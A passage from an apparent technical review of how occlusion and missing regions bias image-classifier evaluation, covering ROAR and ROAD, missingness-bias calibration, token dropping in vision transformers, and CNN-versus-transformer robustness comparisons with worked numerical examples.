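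Retrained accuracy also depends heavily on the shape of the gap. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, applied the procedure to photographs of 200 bird species, removing either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle:

| Share removed | Scattered pixels, accuracy | One rectangle, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
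| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

All these networks were trained and tested on the same kind of damage, so an unfamiliar filler can't explain the difference. The figures confirm that the small drop in accuracy Hooker and colleagues found with scattered pixels is a poor guide to the drop to expect from a solid box.

### Filling the gap from its surroundings

Retraining creates another problem when the masked region depends on the picture. If a task has two classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right", and the masks cover the object, a retrained network could get every answer right from the position of the mask alone.

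Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on nothing but the masks produced by various heat maps, without any of the pictures' pixels. With the most revealing masks it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. They describe the leak with this identity:

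I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

Here C is the class, M the mask and x′ the filled picture, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The left side is what the retrained network can learn about the class. The first term on the right is the information in the visible pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero if the filled picture shows exactly where the mask was, as it does when the fill is a fixed colour.

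This leak matters for masks that follow a heat map or the outline of an object, but it does not affect CutOcclusion, because a rectangle placed at random reveals nothing about the class.

Rong and colleagues' remedy, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The weights are 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours have values of 120, 126, 118 and 124 and the diagonal ones 116, 122, 128 and 118, the missing pixel becomes 488/6 + 484/12, or about 122. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

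ROAD makes the removed region neutral without retraining, so the network under test stays the same. Rong and colleagues ranked eight heat-map methods with and without retraining and measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. When they removed the most important pixels first, the correlation was 0.15 if they filled the gaps with a fixed colour and 0.84 if they used the averaged filler. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

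These results concern the ranking of heat maps and apply only partly to occlusion tests. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so filling an isolated gap from its neighbours restores much of what the tester removed. Inside a large box, the equations produce a smooth blend of the colours around the border. This avoids the hard edge that networks confuse with a truck, but a smooth patch in the middle of a cat is still unlike most training images.

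ROAD also shares ROAR's weakness of scoring heat maps better when they are blurred, though blurring can't add any information about the model. When Song and colleagues blurred various heat maps before using them as masks, accuracy fell, and so the map's score improved, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurred maps produce more compact gaps, which probably destroy more of the picture's content.

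### Dropping tokens from a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) can process a picture with the region left out altogether. A typical ViT divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares and turns each into a token that includes the square's position. The later layers accept any number of tokens, so one can remove part of the picture by deleting its tokens after the positions have been added. The remaining tokens keep their positions. PatchDrop instead sets the pixels of the hidden squares to zero, so the network still receives a token for each one.

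Jain and colleagues compared this method with blacking out the same squares in ResNet-50's input. They used 10,000 ImageNet pictures and removed squares in three orders: random, most salient first and least salient first. Both networks used the same saliency map. ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly and drifted towards classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle". The ViT mostly kept its original predictions even with large parts of the picture missing, and its predictions stayed spread almost evenly over the classes.

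With a quarter of the picture removed, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the original ones, while the ViT's were usually still related. For example, the ViT labelled a flatworm as a sea slug.

When both designs were retrained with a random half of the squares missing from each training picture, ResNet-50 changed its predictions much less often than before, but the ViT behaved almost as before. This is good evidence that deleting tokens did little harm beyond removing content, at least on ImageNet. The tester can therefore examine the original ViT instead of a retrained substitute, which answers the main objection to ROAR.

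The comparison with ResNet-50 is less clear because it changes both the network and how the squares are removed. Jain and colleagues also tested the ViT with the squares blacked out. The ViT still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and deleting the tokens instead reduced the bias further. Some of the advantage therefore comes from the ViT itself or from how it was trained.

Deleting tokens also hides more of the picture than intended when a box doesn't line up with the token grid. Jain and colleagues delete a token if any part of its square is to be removed. A centred box of 112 by 112 pixels covers 25% of a 224 by 224 picture, but it touches 8 rows and 8 columns of tokens, so the ViT would lose about 33% of the picture. For a fair comparison, the tester should align the box with the grid.

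An ordinary CNN can't process an image with a region missing, because deleting a square would leave some filter positions without the values they need, and closing the gap would join parts of the picture that were never neighbours. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) propose a partial substitute called layer masking, which applies the mask to the network's intermediate feature maps as well as its input, so that later layers process only the visible region. They report that this greatly reduces missingness bias, but warn that the shape of the mask can still reveal the class.

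### Correcting the outputs

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave both the picture and the network alone and correct the network's final scores. They measure missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on damaged pictures with how often it does so on clean ones:

missingness bias = Σ q(c) × ln[q(c) / p(c)], summed over the classes c

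Here p(c) is the share of clean pictures that the network assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of damaged pictures that it assigns to c. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the shares are identical. Unlike the DI index, it covers every class and doesn't require knowing the correct labels.

Suppose a network labels half of a set of clean brain scans "tumour" and half "healthy". After random squares are blacked out, it labels 20% of them "tumour" and 80% "healthy". The bias is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.19.

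Their correction, MCal, takes the network's raw scores z, one for each class, and applies a linear map:

corrected scores = Wz + b

W is a table of weights and b a list of offsets. With m classes there are m² + m values to fit, which is only 20 for four classes but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. MCal chooses them by minimising this loss over pairs of clean and damaged pictures:

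loss = average of −ln(corrected probability of the class predicted on the clean picture)

Suppose a network predicts "tumour" on a clean scan, but on the damaged one its raw scores are 1.0 for "tumour" and 1.5 for "healthy". The probability of "tumour" is 38%, and the loss is 0.97. If the correction adds 0.8 to the score for "tumour", the probability rises to 57%, the loss falls to 0.55, and the prediction changes back to "tumour". Every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum, so standard training methods can find the best linear map for the data.

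Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal with a vision transformer on three kinds of medical image. These are the values of missingness bias, averaged over different amounts of damage:

| Images | No correction | Tokens masked | Retrained | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |

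MCal did better than retraining on two of the three datasets, but retraining did about ten times better on the third, brain scans. The comparison favours MCal in one respect, because it used a separate linear map for each level of damage, while a single retrained network had to handle all levels. With one map for all levels, MCal usually did worse than retraining. But fitting a map takes seconds and doesn't require access to the network's internal values.

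The column for masked tokens is more surprising. This approach, which Sridhar and colleagues base on Jain and colleagues' method, reduced the bias only slightly on two datasets and increased it on brain scans. The measure may explain part of this result, since it can't separate a skew caused by the filler from one caused by lost information. Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, and the missing squares completely hide 40% of these tumours. A faultless model that predicts "healthy" whenever no tumour is visible would do so for 70% of the scans. Its missingness bias would be 0.08, even though it made the best use of the visible evidence.

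Lost information is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The skew towards "healthy" persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided the central squares, where a tumour was most likely to be.

The scores after correction are ambiguous in the same way. A map that only makes the model answer "tumour" more often can bring the class shares back to normal without identifying the right patients. The measure also stays at zero if as many scans change from "tumour" to "healthy" as the other way round, because the errors cancel out. Accuracy is therefore a necessary second check. Sridhar and colleagues found that MCal kept accuracy about the same or improved it at every level of damage.

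Where accuracy does improve, the network must already have extracted useful evidence from the visible region, because the linear map receives only the final scores. The damage had shifted those scores. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often superficial, though they allow that it may be harder to correct in some kinds of model. The map may overfit when there are many classes, and for that case they suggest penalising large weights or fitting just one weight per class.

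Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* that networks give systematically unreliable probabilities on such damaged pictures. This differs from a skew towards one class, because a network can predict the right class and still be far too confident.

### Greying out the occluder

Real occluders usually have their own texture, and painting over them removes it. Gijzen and colleagues used this idea to study distraction and to build a more robust classifier, OASIC.

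The study, in which foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than plain grey did, used photographs from the Stanford Cars dataset, irregular cloud-like masks and a network that had trained only on clean pictures. If the mask is the same for each filler, one can split the loss of accuracy into two parts:

total loss = (clean accuracy − accuracy with grey) + (accuracy with grey − accuracy with texture)

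Suppose a network labels 90% of clean car images correctly, 70% when grey masks cover part of the car and 45% when rubble does. Covering the car then accounts for 20 of the 45 points lost, and the rubble's texture accounts for the other 25. Some of those 20 points come from the grey itself rather than the lost information, because the network has never seen grey blobs either. The 25 points therefore measure how much more the rubble's texture lowers accuracy than grey does, not the texture's full effect.

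OASIC tries to recover the part of the loss that comes from texture. It processes each test picture in four steps:

1. Compare the picture's features with those of clean reference cars, one for each of the 196 classes, and give every pixel an anomaly score between 0 and 1.
2. Choose the threshold that best divides the scores into two groups, and paint every pixel above it mid-grey.
3. Average the anomaly scores to estimate how much of the picture is hidden.
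4. Select one of several networks, each fine-tuned on pictures with random grey masks up to a different maximum size, and use it to classify the painted picture.

If the estimate is 57%, for instance, OASIC uses the network trained on masks covering up to 60% of the picture. Fine-tuning on grey makes the filler familiar to the network, so the method combines masking with a form of retraining.

OASIC's area under the accuracy curve was 18.5 points higher than that of a network trained on pictures with vegetation in front of the cars, and 23.7 points higher than that of one trained on clean pictures. The occluders were not painted over for either of those networks, so the gains combine the effects of masking, training on grey and choosing a network by severity. Neither figure measures the accuracy lost to distraction alone. Separate tests of masking and selection showed that both contributed.

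The method is least reliable when occlusion is heaviest. For rubble, the anomaly map scored a random occluded pixel higher than a random visible one 94.4% of the time when 20% of the picture was hidden, but only 58.4% of the time when 80% was hidden. Guessing would give 50%. At 80% occlusion, OASIC must often be painting over parts of the car and leaving rubble in view.

### Diagnosing a model or improving it

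All these methods can help explain a model's errors, and some can also reduce them, but the two uses need different scores. In a diagnosis, the tester knows where the occluder is because they pasted it. Suppose a ViT correctly labels 85% of clean pictures, 60% with rubble pasted on, and 72% when the tester deletes the tokens under the rubble. About 12 points of the 25-point loss then come from the rubble's appearance and 13 from the missing content. Deleting tokens does not change the network, so the result describes the model the tester set out to study.

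Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use token dropping purely for diagnosis. They delete one of the 196 tokens at a time and record how far the network's confidence in the correct class falls. They divide the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it, so a ratio above 1 means the most influential token lies outside the box. On pictures that all their models labelled correctly, the average ratio was 0.64 for a ViT trained on labels and 0.35 for a ViT of the same design trained with DINO, which needs no labels. Some of the highest ratios came from pictures where the network relied on a watermark.

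Deleting one token at a time can miss evidence that appears twice. If either ear is enough for the network to recognize a cat, removing one may change nothing, although hiding both would cause an error, so an occlusion test still has to remove larger regions.

The 72% in the ViT example would be misleading for a classifier in use. A camera behind a hedge doesn't record which pixels are leaves, so the relevant figure is either 60% or the accuracy of a complete system that finds the leaves itself and sometimes makes mistakes. OASIC's scores reflect such mistakes because it has to locate the occluders from the image.

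Retraining and MCal each produce a different classifier, whose score should not be reported as the original's. Both also adapt to the filler used in fitting. A developer who fits MCal to black squares has corrected the skew that black squares cause, and needs to test the result on images occluded by leaves before relying on it to classify objects behind a hedge.

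## Comparing architectures when their training differs

A network can also adapt to an occluder during its ordinary training. If only one of two networks has trained on pictures with missing regions, a test that removes regions will favour it, whatever its design. Several papers report that vision transformers withstand occlusion better than CNNs, and some of their evidence comes from networks whose training differed in this way.

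### The PatchDrop experiments

Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, made a prominent case for transformers. They divided ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid and set the pixels in some of the squares to zero. PatchDrop, as they call the test, has three forms:

- Random PatchDrop removes squares at random. Removing 100 of the 196 squares, for example, hides 51% of the picture.
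- Salient PatchDrop removes the squares that hold the top Q% of the foreground information, according to the attention map of a ViT trained with DINO.
- Non-salient PatchDrop removes the squares that hold the least foreground information.

In the salient form, Q is a share of the foreground information rather than of the area, and half of that information may lie in only 10% of the pixels.

DeiT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters, labelled 70% of the pictures correctly when half the squares in each were removed at random. ResNet-50, with 23 million parameters, labelled 0.1% correctly, which is chance level. DeiT-B, a larger transformer, labelled 37% correctly with 90% of each picture removed.

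Naseer and colleagues also compared the final features, the numbers a network uses to compute its class scores, before and after removing half the squares. The correlation was 0.77 for DeiT-B and 0.13 for ResNet-50. They attribute DeiT-B's higher correlation to self-attention, the operation through which tokens influence one another, because its deeper layers attended mostly to the squares still visible.

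### Differences in training

DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are nearly the same size but are usually trained very differently. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes both recipes. DeiT normally trains for 300 passes through the data, with augmentations that include MixUp, CutMix and random erasing. ResNet-50 normally trains for 100 passes and uses none of these three. The usual training for DeiT-S therefore includes many pictures with a rectangle erased or replaced, while the usual training for ResNet-50 does not.

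Naseer and colleagues' results on noise, blur and other common corruptions suggest how much training can matter. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7, compared with 54.6 for DeiT-S. Training ResNet-50 with AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each picture, lowered its error to 65.3, closing about half the gap without changing the architecture.

Another of their experiments shows that ResNet-50 classifies images with large black areas poorly even when nothing covers the object. They shrank each picture to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 canvas, so that 67% of the input was black. DeiT-S labelled 62.9% of these pictures correctly and ResNet-50 only 5.4%. Shrinking removes some detail, but evidently left enough for DeiT-S to classify most of the pictures. This weakness is not strictly a lack of occlusion robustness, but it probably accounts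 for much of ResNet-50's collapse in accuracy under PatchDrop.

Augmentation doesn't explain the whole difference between the designs. Naseer and colleagues trained both without augmentation on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, and the DeiT networks still did better under PatchDrop. However, these networks were weak, and the DeiT-S labelled only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly.

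### Squares that match the transformer's tokens

PatchDrop removes squares on the same 14 by 14 grid that DeiT uses to cut a picture into tokens, so each removed square blanks exactly one token. If the squares were 8 pixels wide instead of 16, each token would contain four of them. Removing half the squares at random would still hide 50% of the picture, but the share of intact tokens would fall from 50% to (1/2)⁴, or about 6%.

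Naseer and colleagues tested this possibility with several other grids. The transformers did better when each removed square covered whole tokens, as on a 7 by 7 grid, where each square covers exactly four. But they stayed well ahead of ResNet-50 even when the researchers shifted the grid out of alignment or removed individual pixels, so alignment can't explain their whole advantage. The advantage shrank considerably on a 4 by 4 grid, perhaps because such large squares often hide everything that identifies the object.

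ResNet-50 is a poor reference here, because any network that does better than guessing will beat it. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, included ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that borrows much of its design and training from transformers. They used 5,000 ImageNet pictures that were fairly easy when clean. These are some of the accuracies:

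| Network | Clean | Half removed, 16-pixel squares | Half removed, 8-pixel squares | Top 50% of salient content removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 96.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% | 44.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 97.2% | 70.1% | 23.9% | 88.2% |
| Swin-T | 97.2% | 91.1% | 85.4% | 90.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 97.8% | 88.8% | 58.1% | 92.6% |
| ViT-B | 97.5% | 89.2% | 40.0% | 85.3% |
| Swin-B | 97.6% | 93.3% | 88.4% | 93.0% |

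With 16-pixel squares, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B score almost the same, but ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, which are both CNNs, differ by 86 points. Convolution itself therefore does not explain ResNet-50's poor result.

The size of the squares changes the ranking. ViT-B is slightly ahead of ConvNeXt-B when each square covers one ViT token, but 18 points behind when the squares are half as wide. The ranking also reverses for the smaller models. ViT-S leads ConvNeXt-S 85.1% to 74.4% with large squares but trails 25.9% to 37.9% with small ones, and ViT-T goes from slightly ahead of ConvNeXt-T to far behind. The large squares' alignment with the tokens is a likely cause, although small squares also add more edges.

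Swin's results support this explanation. It starts from patches only 4 pixels wide, so both sizes of square remove whole patches, and it loses little accuracy when the squares shrink. ConvNeXt also starts by cutting the picture into patches that don't overlap, but it loses 30 points or more, so Swin's large lead over ConvNeXt on small black squares must have some other cause.

ResNet-50's accuracy also seems to depend more on how much of the picture is black than on how much of the object is missing. It labels 44.8% of the pictures correctly without the most salient half of their content, but only 2.4% without a random half of the squares. The salient content often occupies few squares, so removing it leaves less of the picture black.

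### Giving both designs the same training

To separate design from training, researchers need results for each design under each recipe. Here is an invented example, with accuracy on occluded images:

| | Plain training | Training with CutMix |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 20% | 60% |
| Transformer | 35% | 65% |

The plain CNN and the CutMix transformer differ by 45 points. When both architectures are trained the same way, the difference is 15 points under the plain recipe and 5 under CutMix. The transformer's advantage is real in this case, but its size depends on the recipe, so no single number describes the effect of the architecture.

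Bai and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S with similar sizes and clean accuracies, then pasted adversarial patches on the test images. CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy under this attack from 19.7% to 49.1%, compared with 47.7% for DeiT-S. Unlike ordinary occluders, adversarial patches are chosen to cause errors, so the result may not apply to PatchDrop.

Training two architectures identically can also be unfair to one of them. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) object that Bai and colleagues shortened DeiT's training and removed some of its augmentations, which made it perform much worse than usual. Pinto and colleagues argue for comparing each design at its best, with its own training recipe. Their tests, which included background bias, texture bias and confidence, found no clear winner between ConvNeXt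 and transformers, but none was designed to measure robustness to occlusion.

Comparing each design using its own best training recipe is sensible for someone choosing a classifier to use. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether self-attention causes the difference in robustness, because the best recipe for one design may include more training on images with missing regions than the best recipe for the other. Reporting several recipes for both designs would serve both purposes but require more training runs.

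Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) came close to such a comparison in *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling*. They trained ViT-S and ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without augmentation. They also gave some copies masked pretraining, in which a network learns to fill in missing squares of unlabelled images. The final training used the same DeiT-style settings for both architectures.

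Masked pretraining made both designs more robust to missing squares, and so, to a lesser extent, did augmentations that remove or replace part of the picture. ViT-S still had the better accuracy curve, which Li and colleagues attribute to the greater flexibility of self-attention. This is better evidence for an architectural advantage than the original comparison with ResNet-50, but the test again removed squares of 16 by 16 pixels, the size of a typical ViT token. The shared settings were also developed for a transformer and may not have suited ResNet-50. Masked pretraining exposes a model to nearly the same distortion as the test, so its large gains are weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of occluders.

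### Matched pairs of ConvNeXt and Swin

Another approach is to compare designs that are already similar. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) pairs each size of ConvNeXt with the corresponding Swin. The two small versions, for instance, each have 50 million parameters, and their ImageNet accuracies are 83.1% and 83.2%.

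Ruiz and colleagues repeated Random PatchDrop on these pairs. Older CNNs had lost half their accuracy with about 10% of the squares removed and nearly all of it with 40% removed, but ConvNeXt kept a large part of its accuracy even beyond 50%. Swin was slightly ahead of ConvNeXt up to 50% and much further ahead beyond that. Matching the pairs therefore reduced the transformers' advantage but did not remove it.

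Real occluders, unlike black squares, contain something to recognise. In *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023), Lee, Bargal and colleagues replaced squares of each test picture with squares from another photograph. As they replaced more of the picture, ConvNeXt's accuracy fell much faster than Swin's. They call this an "incontrovertible difference" between modern CNNs and vision transformers.

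The test becomes ambiguous at high levels of replacement. Suppose half the squares come from a photograph of a cat and half from one of a truck. The correct answer is "cat" if the tester started with the cat and "truck" if they started with the truck, but the mixed picture may be identical in both cases. No network can average more than 50% on such pictures, so some of the answers that count as errors are reasonable. This limit applies equally to Swin and ConvNeXt and therefore doesn't explain the gap between them.

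Lee and colleagues then retrained both designs with Patch Mixing, which turns the same distortion into an augmentation:

1. Divide two training pictures into a 7 by 7 grid.
2. Choose a random share of the squares and replace them in one picture with the squares from the other.
3. Mix the labels in the same proportion, as CutMix does, and smooth them slightly.

After this training, ConvNeXt did about as well as the original Swin on pictures with replaced squares, while Swin's own performance hardly changed on average. Lee and colleagues conclude that Patch Mixing lets CNNs ignore irrelevant regions, as transformers already can. ConvNeXt may instead have adapted to this particular distortion, especially since one version of the test used the same 7 by 7 grid as the training.

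Their other tests help to distinguish the two explanations. They used ImageNet pictures with pasted cut-outs of unrelated objects, simulated scenes from Ruiz and colleagues, and photographs of objects behind blocks or cardboard. For the last two, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's top five. The first figure in each cell is for the original network, the second for the one trained with Patch Mixing:

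| Network | Clean ImageNet | Pasted cut-outs | Simulated scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% → 82.1% | 47.6% → 48.9% | 25.4% → 26.1% | 40.4% → 42.6% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% → 81.3% | 56.5% → 57.2% | 18.4% → 18.9% | 41.9% → 40.2% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 83.1% → 83.2% | 49.4% → 50.1% | 21.9% → 25.8% | 48.4% → 48.4% |
| Swin-S | 83.2% → 82.9% | 60.4% → 60.2% | 20.5% → 18.2% | 44.3% → 48.2% |

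Swin-T led ConvNeXt-T by 8.9 points on the pasted cut-outs, and Patch Mixing closed only 1.3 points of that gap. For the small versions of the models, it closed 0.7 of 11 points. ConvNeXt had caught up on the distortion used in its training, but hardly at all on a different one. This suggests that it caught up mainly because it was familiar with the distortion, and that Swin has a real advantage on pasted cut-outs.

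On the photographs, Patch Mixing raised the score of Swin-S by 3.9 points but lowered that of Swin-T by 1.7. The dataset has only a little over 40 objects, so these opposite changes may well be due to chance.

Even these matched pairs differ in training, since each architecture kept its original training script. The networks retrained with Patch Mixing were also trained without random erasing, because using both removed too much information and lowered accuracy. The networks before and after retraining therefore differ in two augmentations.

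### Occluders that narrow the gap

In the simulated scenes, the ranking depends on the scoring method. ConvNeXt has the higher accuracy, but Ruiz and colleagues found that it recognises simulated objects better in general. They therefore took only the pictures that a network labelled correctly without an occluder, and measured the share it still labelled correctly with one. On this measure, the two networks were roughly equal for most occluder positions, and Swin was ahead when the occluder was directly in front of the object. Lee and colleagues' raw accuracies put ConvNeXt ahead because they included its advantage on unoccluded scenes.

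Malik and colleagues also found little difference between ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B for salient content, and both did better than ViT-B. They think ViT-B's pretraining on more images may explain its good results on other corruptions, so its training is not fully comparable with that of the other two.

The conference abstract *A deeper look into occlusion types and their impact on object recognition* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, May 2026) reports another case, in which horizontal lines covered about a quarter of the picture and blended in colour with either the object or the background. Transformers were far more robust than standard CNNs such as ResNet, but ConvNeXt was about as robust as the transformers. Black lines harmed the standard CNNs much more than coloured ones did, while the colour made little difference to the transformers and ConvNeXt. This agrees with the evidence that ResNet's difficulty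 with black squares is partly a reaction to the filler. The abstract gives no accuracies, so it isn't clear how closely ConvNeXt matched the transformers.

A matched comparison from 2025 favours the transformer more strongly. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* tests a CNN and a ViT with equal clean accuracy, both from the original CLIP models, with 178 million and 150 million parameters respectively. The ViT had a large lead under snow and rain, and its normalised area under the curve was 15.6 points higher than the CNN's when grey squares covered cells of a 10 by 10 grid. Those cells are about 22 pixels wide and do not line up with the ViT's 16-pixel tokens, so alignment can't explain the result. Under vertical bars, the ViT's lead was only 4.5 points. The CNN is an enlarged ResNet, so we can't tell from these results how a CLIP model based on ConvNeXt would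 have done.

### Training on distortions like those in the test

The same problem affects tests with noise, blur and other corruptions. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, studied how far success on such a test depends on similar distortions in training. They measured similarity with this distance:

distance = smallest value of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖ over sampled training distortions a

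Here f is the average change a distortion makes to a network's internal features, and c stands for examples of the test corruption. Only the nearest training distortion counts, so if three lie 2, 9 and 12 units from the test corruption, the distance is 2.

They chose the smallest value because a network can learn to handle a corruption that appears in only a small share of its training pictures. When they trained networks on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixels over the picture, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. For occlusion, this suggests that even occasional use of CutMix or random erasing may prepare a network for a pasted rectangle.

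Mintun and colleagues then compared 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations on CIFAR-10. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks generally did better on corruptions that resembled something in their training. The resemblance can be indirect. For example, overlaid shifted copies of a picture look rather like motion blur, and networks trained on them did much better on motion blur without training on it, so leaving the exact test corruption out of training is a weak safeguard.

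"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" introduces a set of ten corruptions that differ from those in ImageNet-C but are about equally hard for a ResNet-50 with standard training. That model's error rate was 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new set. Training with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise inside a square, lowered the error rate to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6% on the new set, so its advantage over standard training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. AugMix's advantage shrank less, from 8.9 points to 5.3. Some augmentations therefore bring a more general improvement, but a single set of test corruptions can't show how general it is.

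One of the new corruptions, a checkerboard of blank squares, is close to an occlusion test. The ordinary network mislabelled 49.4% of these pictures, and one trained with AutoAugment, a learned mixture of changes to colour and geometry, mislabelled 43.8%. Mintun and colleagues suggest that AutoAugment helped because its geometric changes leave parts of the picture empty. A researcher who checks a training recipe only for CutMix and random erasing could miss this exposure to partly empty pictures.

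Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar distortions for the final test, just as one keeps separate test images. For a CNN and a transformer both trained with CutMix, irregular or soft-edged occluders would be a better choice for that set than more pasted rectangles.

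## Testing with real and artificial occluders

Photographs with real occluders would make a good final test for networks trained on pasted rectangles, because a branch or a passer-by looks little like a rectangle. But a photograph of a cat behind a branch has no matching version without the branch, so researchers have to compare accuracy on such photographs with accuracy on photographs of other cats, or of the same cat at another moment. Artificial occluders look less natural, but they let researchers test the same picture with and without occlusion.

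### Paired and unpaired comparisons

With pairs of pictures, one can count how individual answers change. A harmful flip is a picture that the network labels correctly when clean and wrongly when occluded. A helpful flip is the reverse. The loss of accuracy is the difference between the two counts:

drop = (harmful flips − helpful flips) / number of pictures

Suppose a network labels 900 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly and 800 of the occluded versions, with 120 harmful flips and 20 helpful ones. The drop is 10 points. Its standard error, which measures random variation, is:

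standard error = √[h + g − (h − g)² / n] / n

h is the number of harmful flips, g the number of helpful ones and n the number of pictures. The result is 1.1 points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±2.2 points. Two separate sets of 1,000 pictures with the same accuracies would give a margin of ±3.1 points.

Pairing also removes a bias that a larger test set can't correct. Objects behind other objects tend to be farther from the camera, so they often look smaller. Suppose a network correctly labels 90% of unoccluded nearby cats but only 75% of unoccluded distant ones. If the clean photographs show nearby cats, the occluded ones show distant cats, and occlusion itself lowers accuracy by 10 points, an unpaired test will show a drop of 25 points.

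Blur, pose and scene can cause errors similar to those caused by occlusion. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of aeroplanes, which often appear against a blue background. A network can use the sky as a clue, and the sky influences its prediction more when something hides most of the aeroplane. If the occluded photographs show more sky than the clean ones, the network may seem better at recognising partly hidden aeroplanes than it is.

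### Real occlusion from video frames

The test that Kassaw and colleagues used to compare 14 combinations of model and training method is called IRUO, for Image Recognition Under Occlusion. It comes from OVIS, a collection of videos whose makers had already marked each object's position and degree of occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues built IRUO in four steps:

1. Crop each marked object from the video frames, using a square with a margin of 20 pixels.
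2. Keep OVIS's three levels of severity: nothing hidden, up to half the object hidden, and more than half hidden.
3. Remove boats and vehicles, which had very few unoccluded examples. This leaves 23 classes.
4. Divide the videos so that about 70% of each class goes into the training set and 30% into the test set.

Dividing the pictures by video prevents nearly identical frames of one animal from appearing in both sets, but the test pictures still aren't independent of one another. The 26,400 test pictures show only about 1,000 of the roughly 3,500 objects in the videos, so the random error is larger than it would be for 26,400 independent pictures.

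All the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Kassaw and colleagues fine-tuned them only on IRUO's unoccluded pictures, citing earlier work in which training on occluded pictures had not helped. So none of the networks was trained on IRUO's real occluders, although those trained with CutMix had been trained on pictures with pasted rectangles.

The occluded pictures in IRUO seem to be harder for other reasons too. To compare classifiers with human observers, Kassaw and colleagues selected a subset without blurred pictures or very small objects. Swin with MixUp lost 29.7 points between no occlusion and heavy occlusion on the full test set, but only 16.8 points on this subset. All 14 such combinations lost at least 10 points less on the subset. Blur and size may not explain the whole difference, because the subset also gives every class equal weight and has few pictures. But results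 on the full test set probably overstate the loss from occlusion alone.

IRUO also doesn't record what kind of object is in front. If one cat hides most of another, a network can get the label "cat" right by using features of the cat in front, which makes it seem more robust than it is. If a person stands in front of a parrot, the prediction "person" counts as an error even though it correctly names the most visible object, so the network seems less robust than it is.

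### Artificial occluders on the same objects

To test whether artificial occluders could replace real ones, Kassaw and colleagues added five types to IRUO's unoccluded pictures: black boxes, white boxes, boxes of random noise, zebra-print boxes and cut-outs of objects from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. They placed each box's centre at random anywhere in the picture and drew its height and width from a normal distribution with a mean of half the picture's side. They shrank the cut-outs to a quarter of the picture's area and placed them near the middle.

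OVIS provides an outline of every object, so occlusion is measured as the share of the object hidden instead of the share of the picture. However, each picture has only one version for each type of occluder, and that version falls into one severity level. The pictures with more than half the object hidden are therefore not the same ones as those with less than half hidden. The average amount hidden within a level can also differ between real and artificial occluders.

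They then asked whether all six types of occluder, the real one and the five artificial ones, rank the 14 combinations in the same order. They used the Friedman test, which calculates:

Q = 12n / [k(k + 1)] × Σ [r̄ − (k + 1)/2]², summed over the k models

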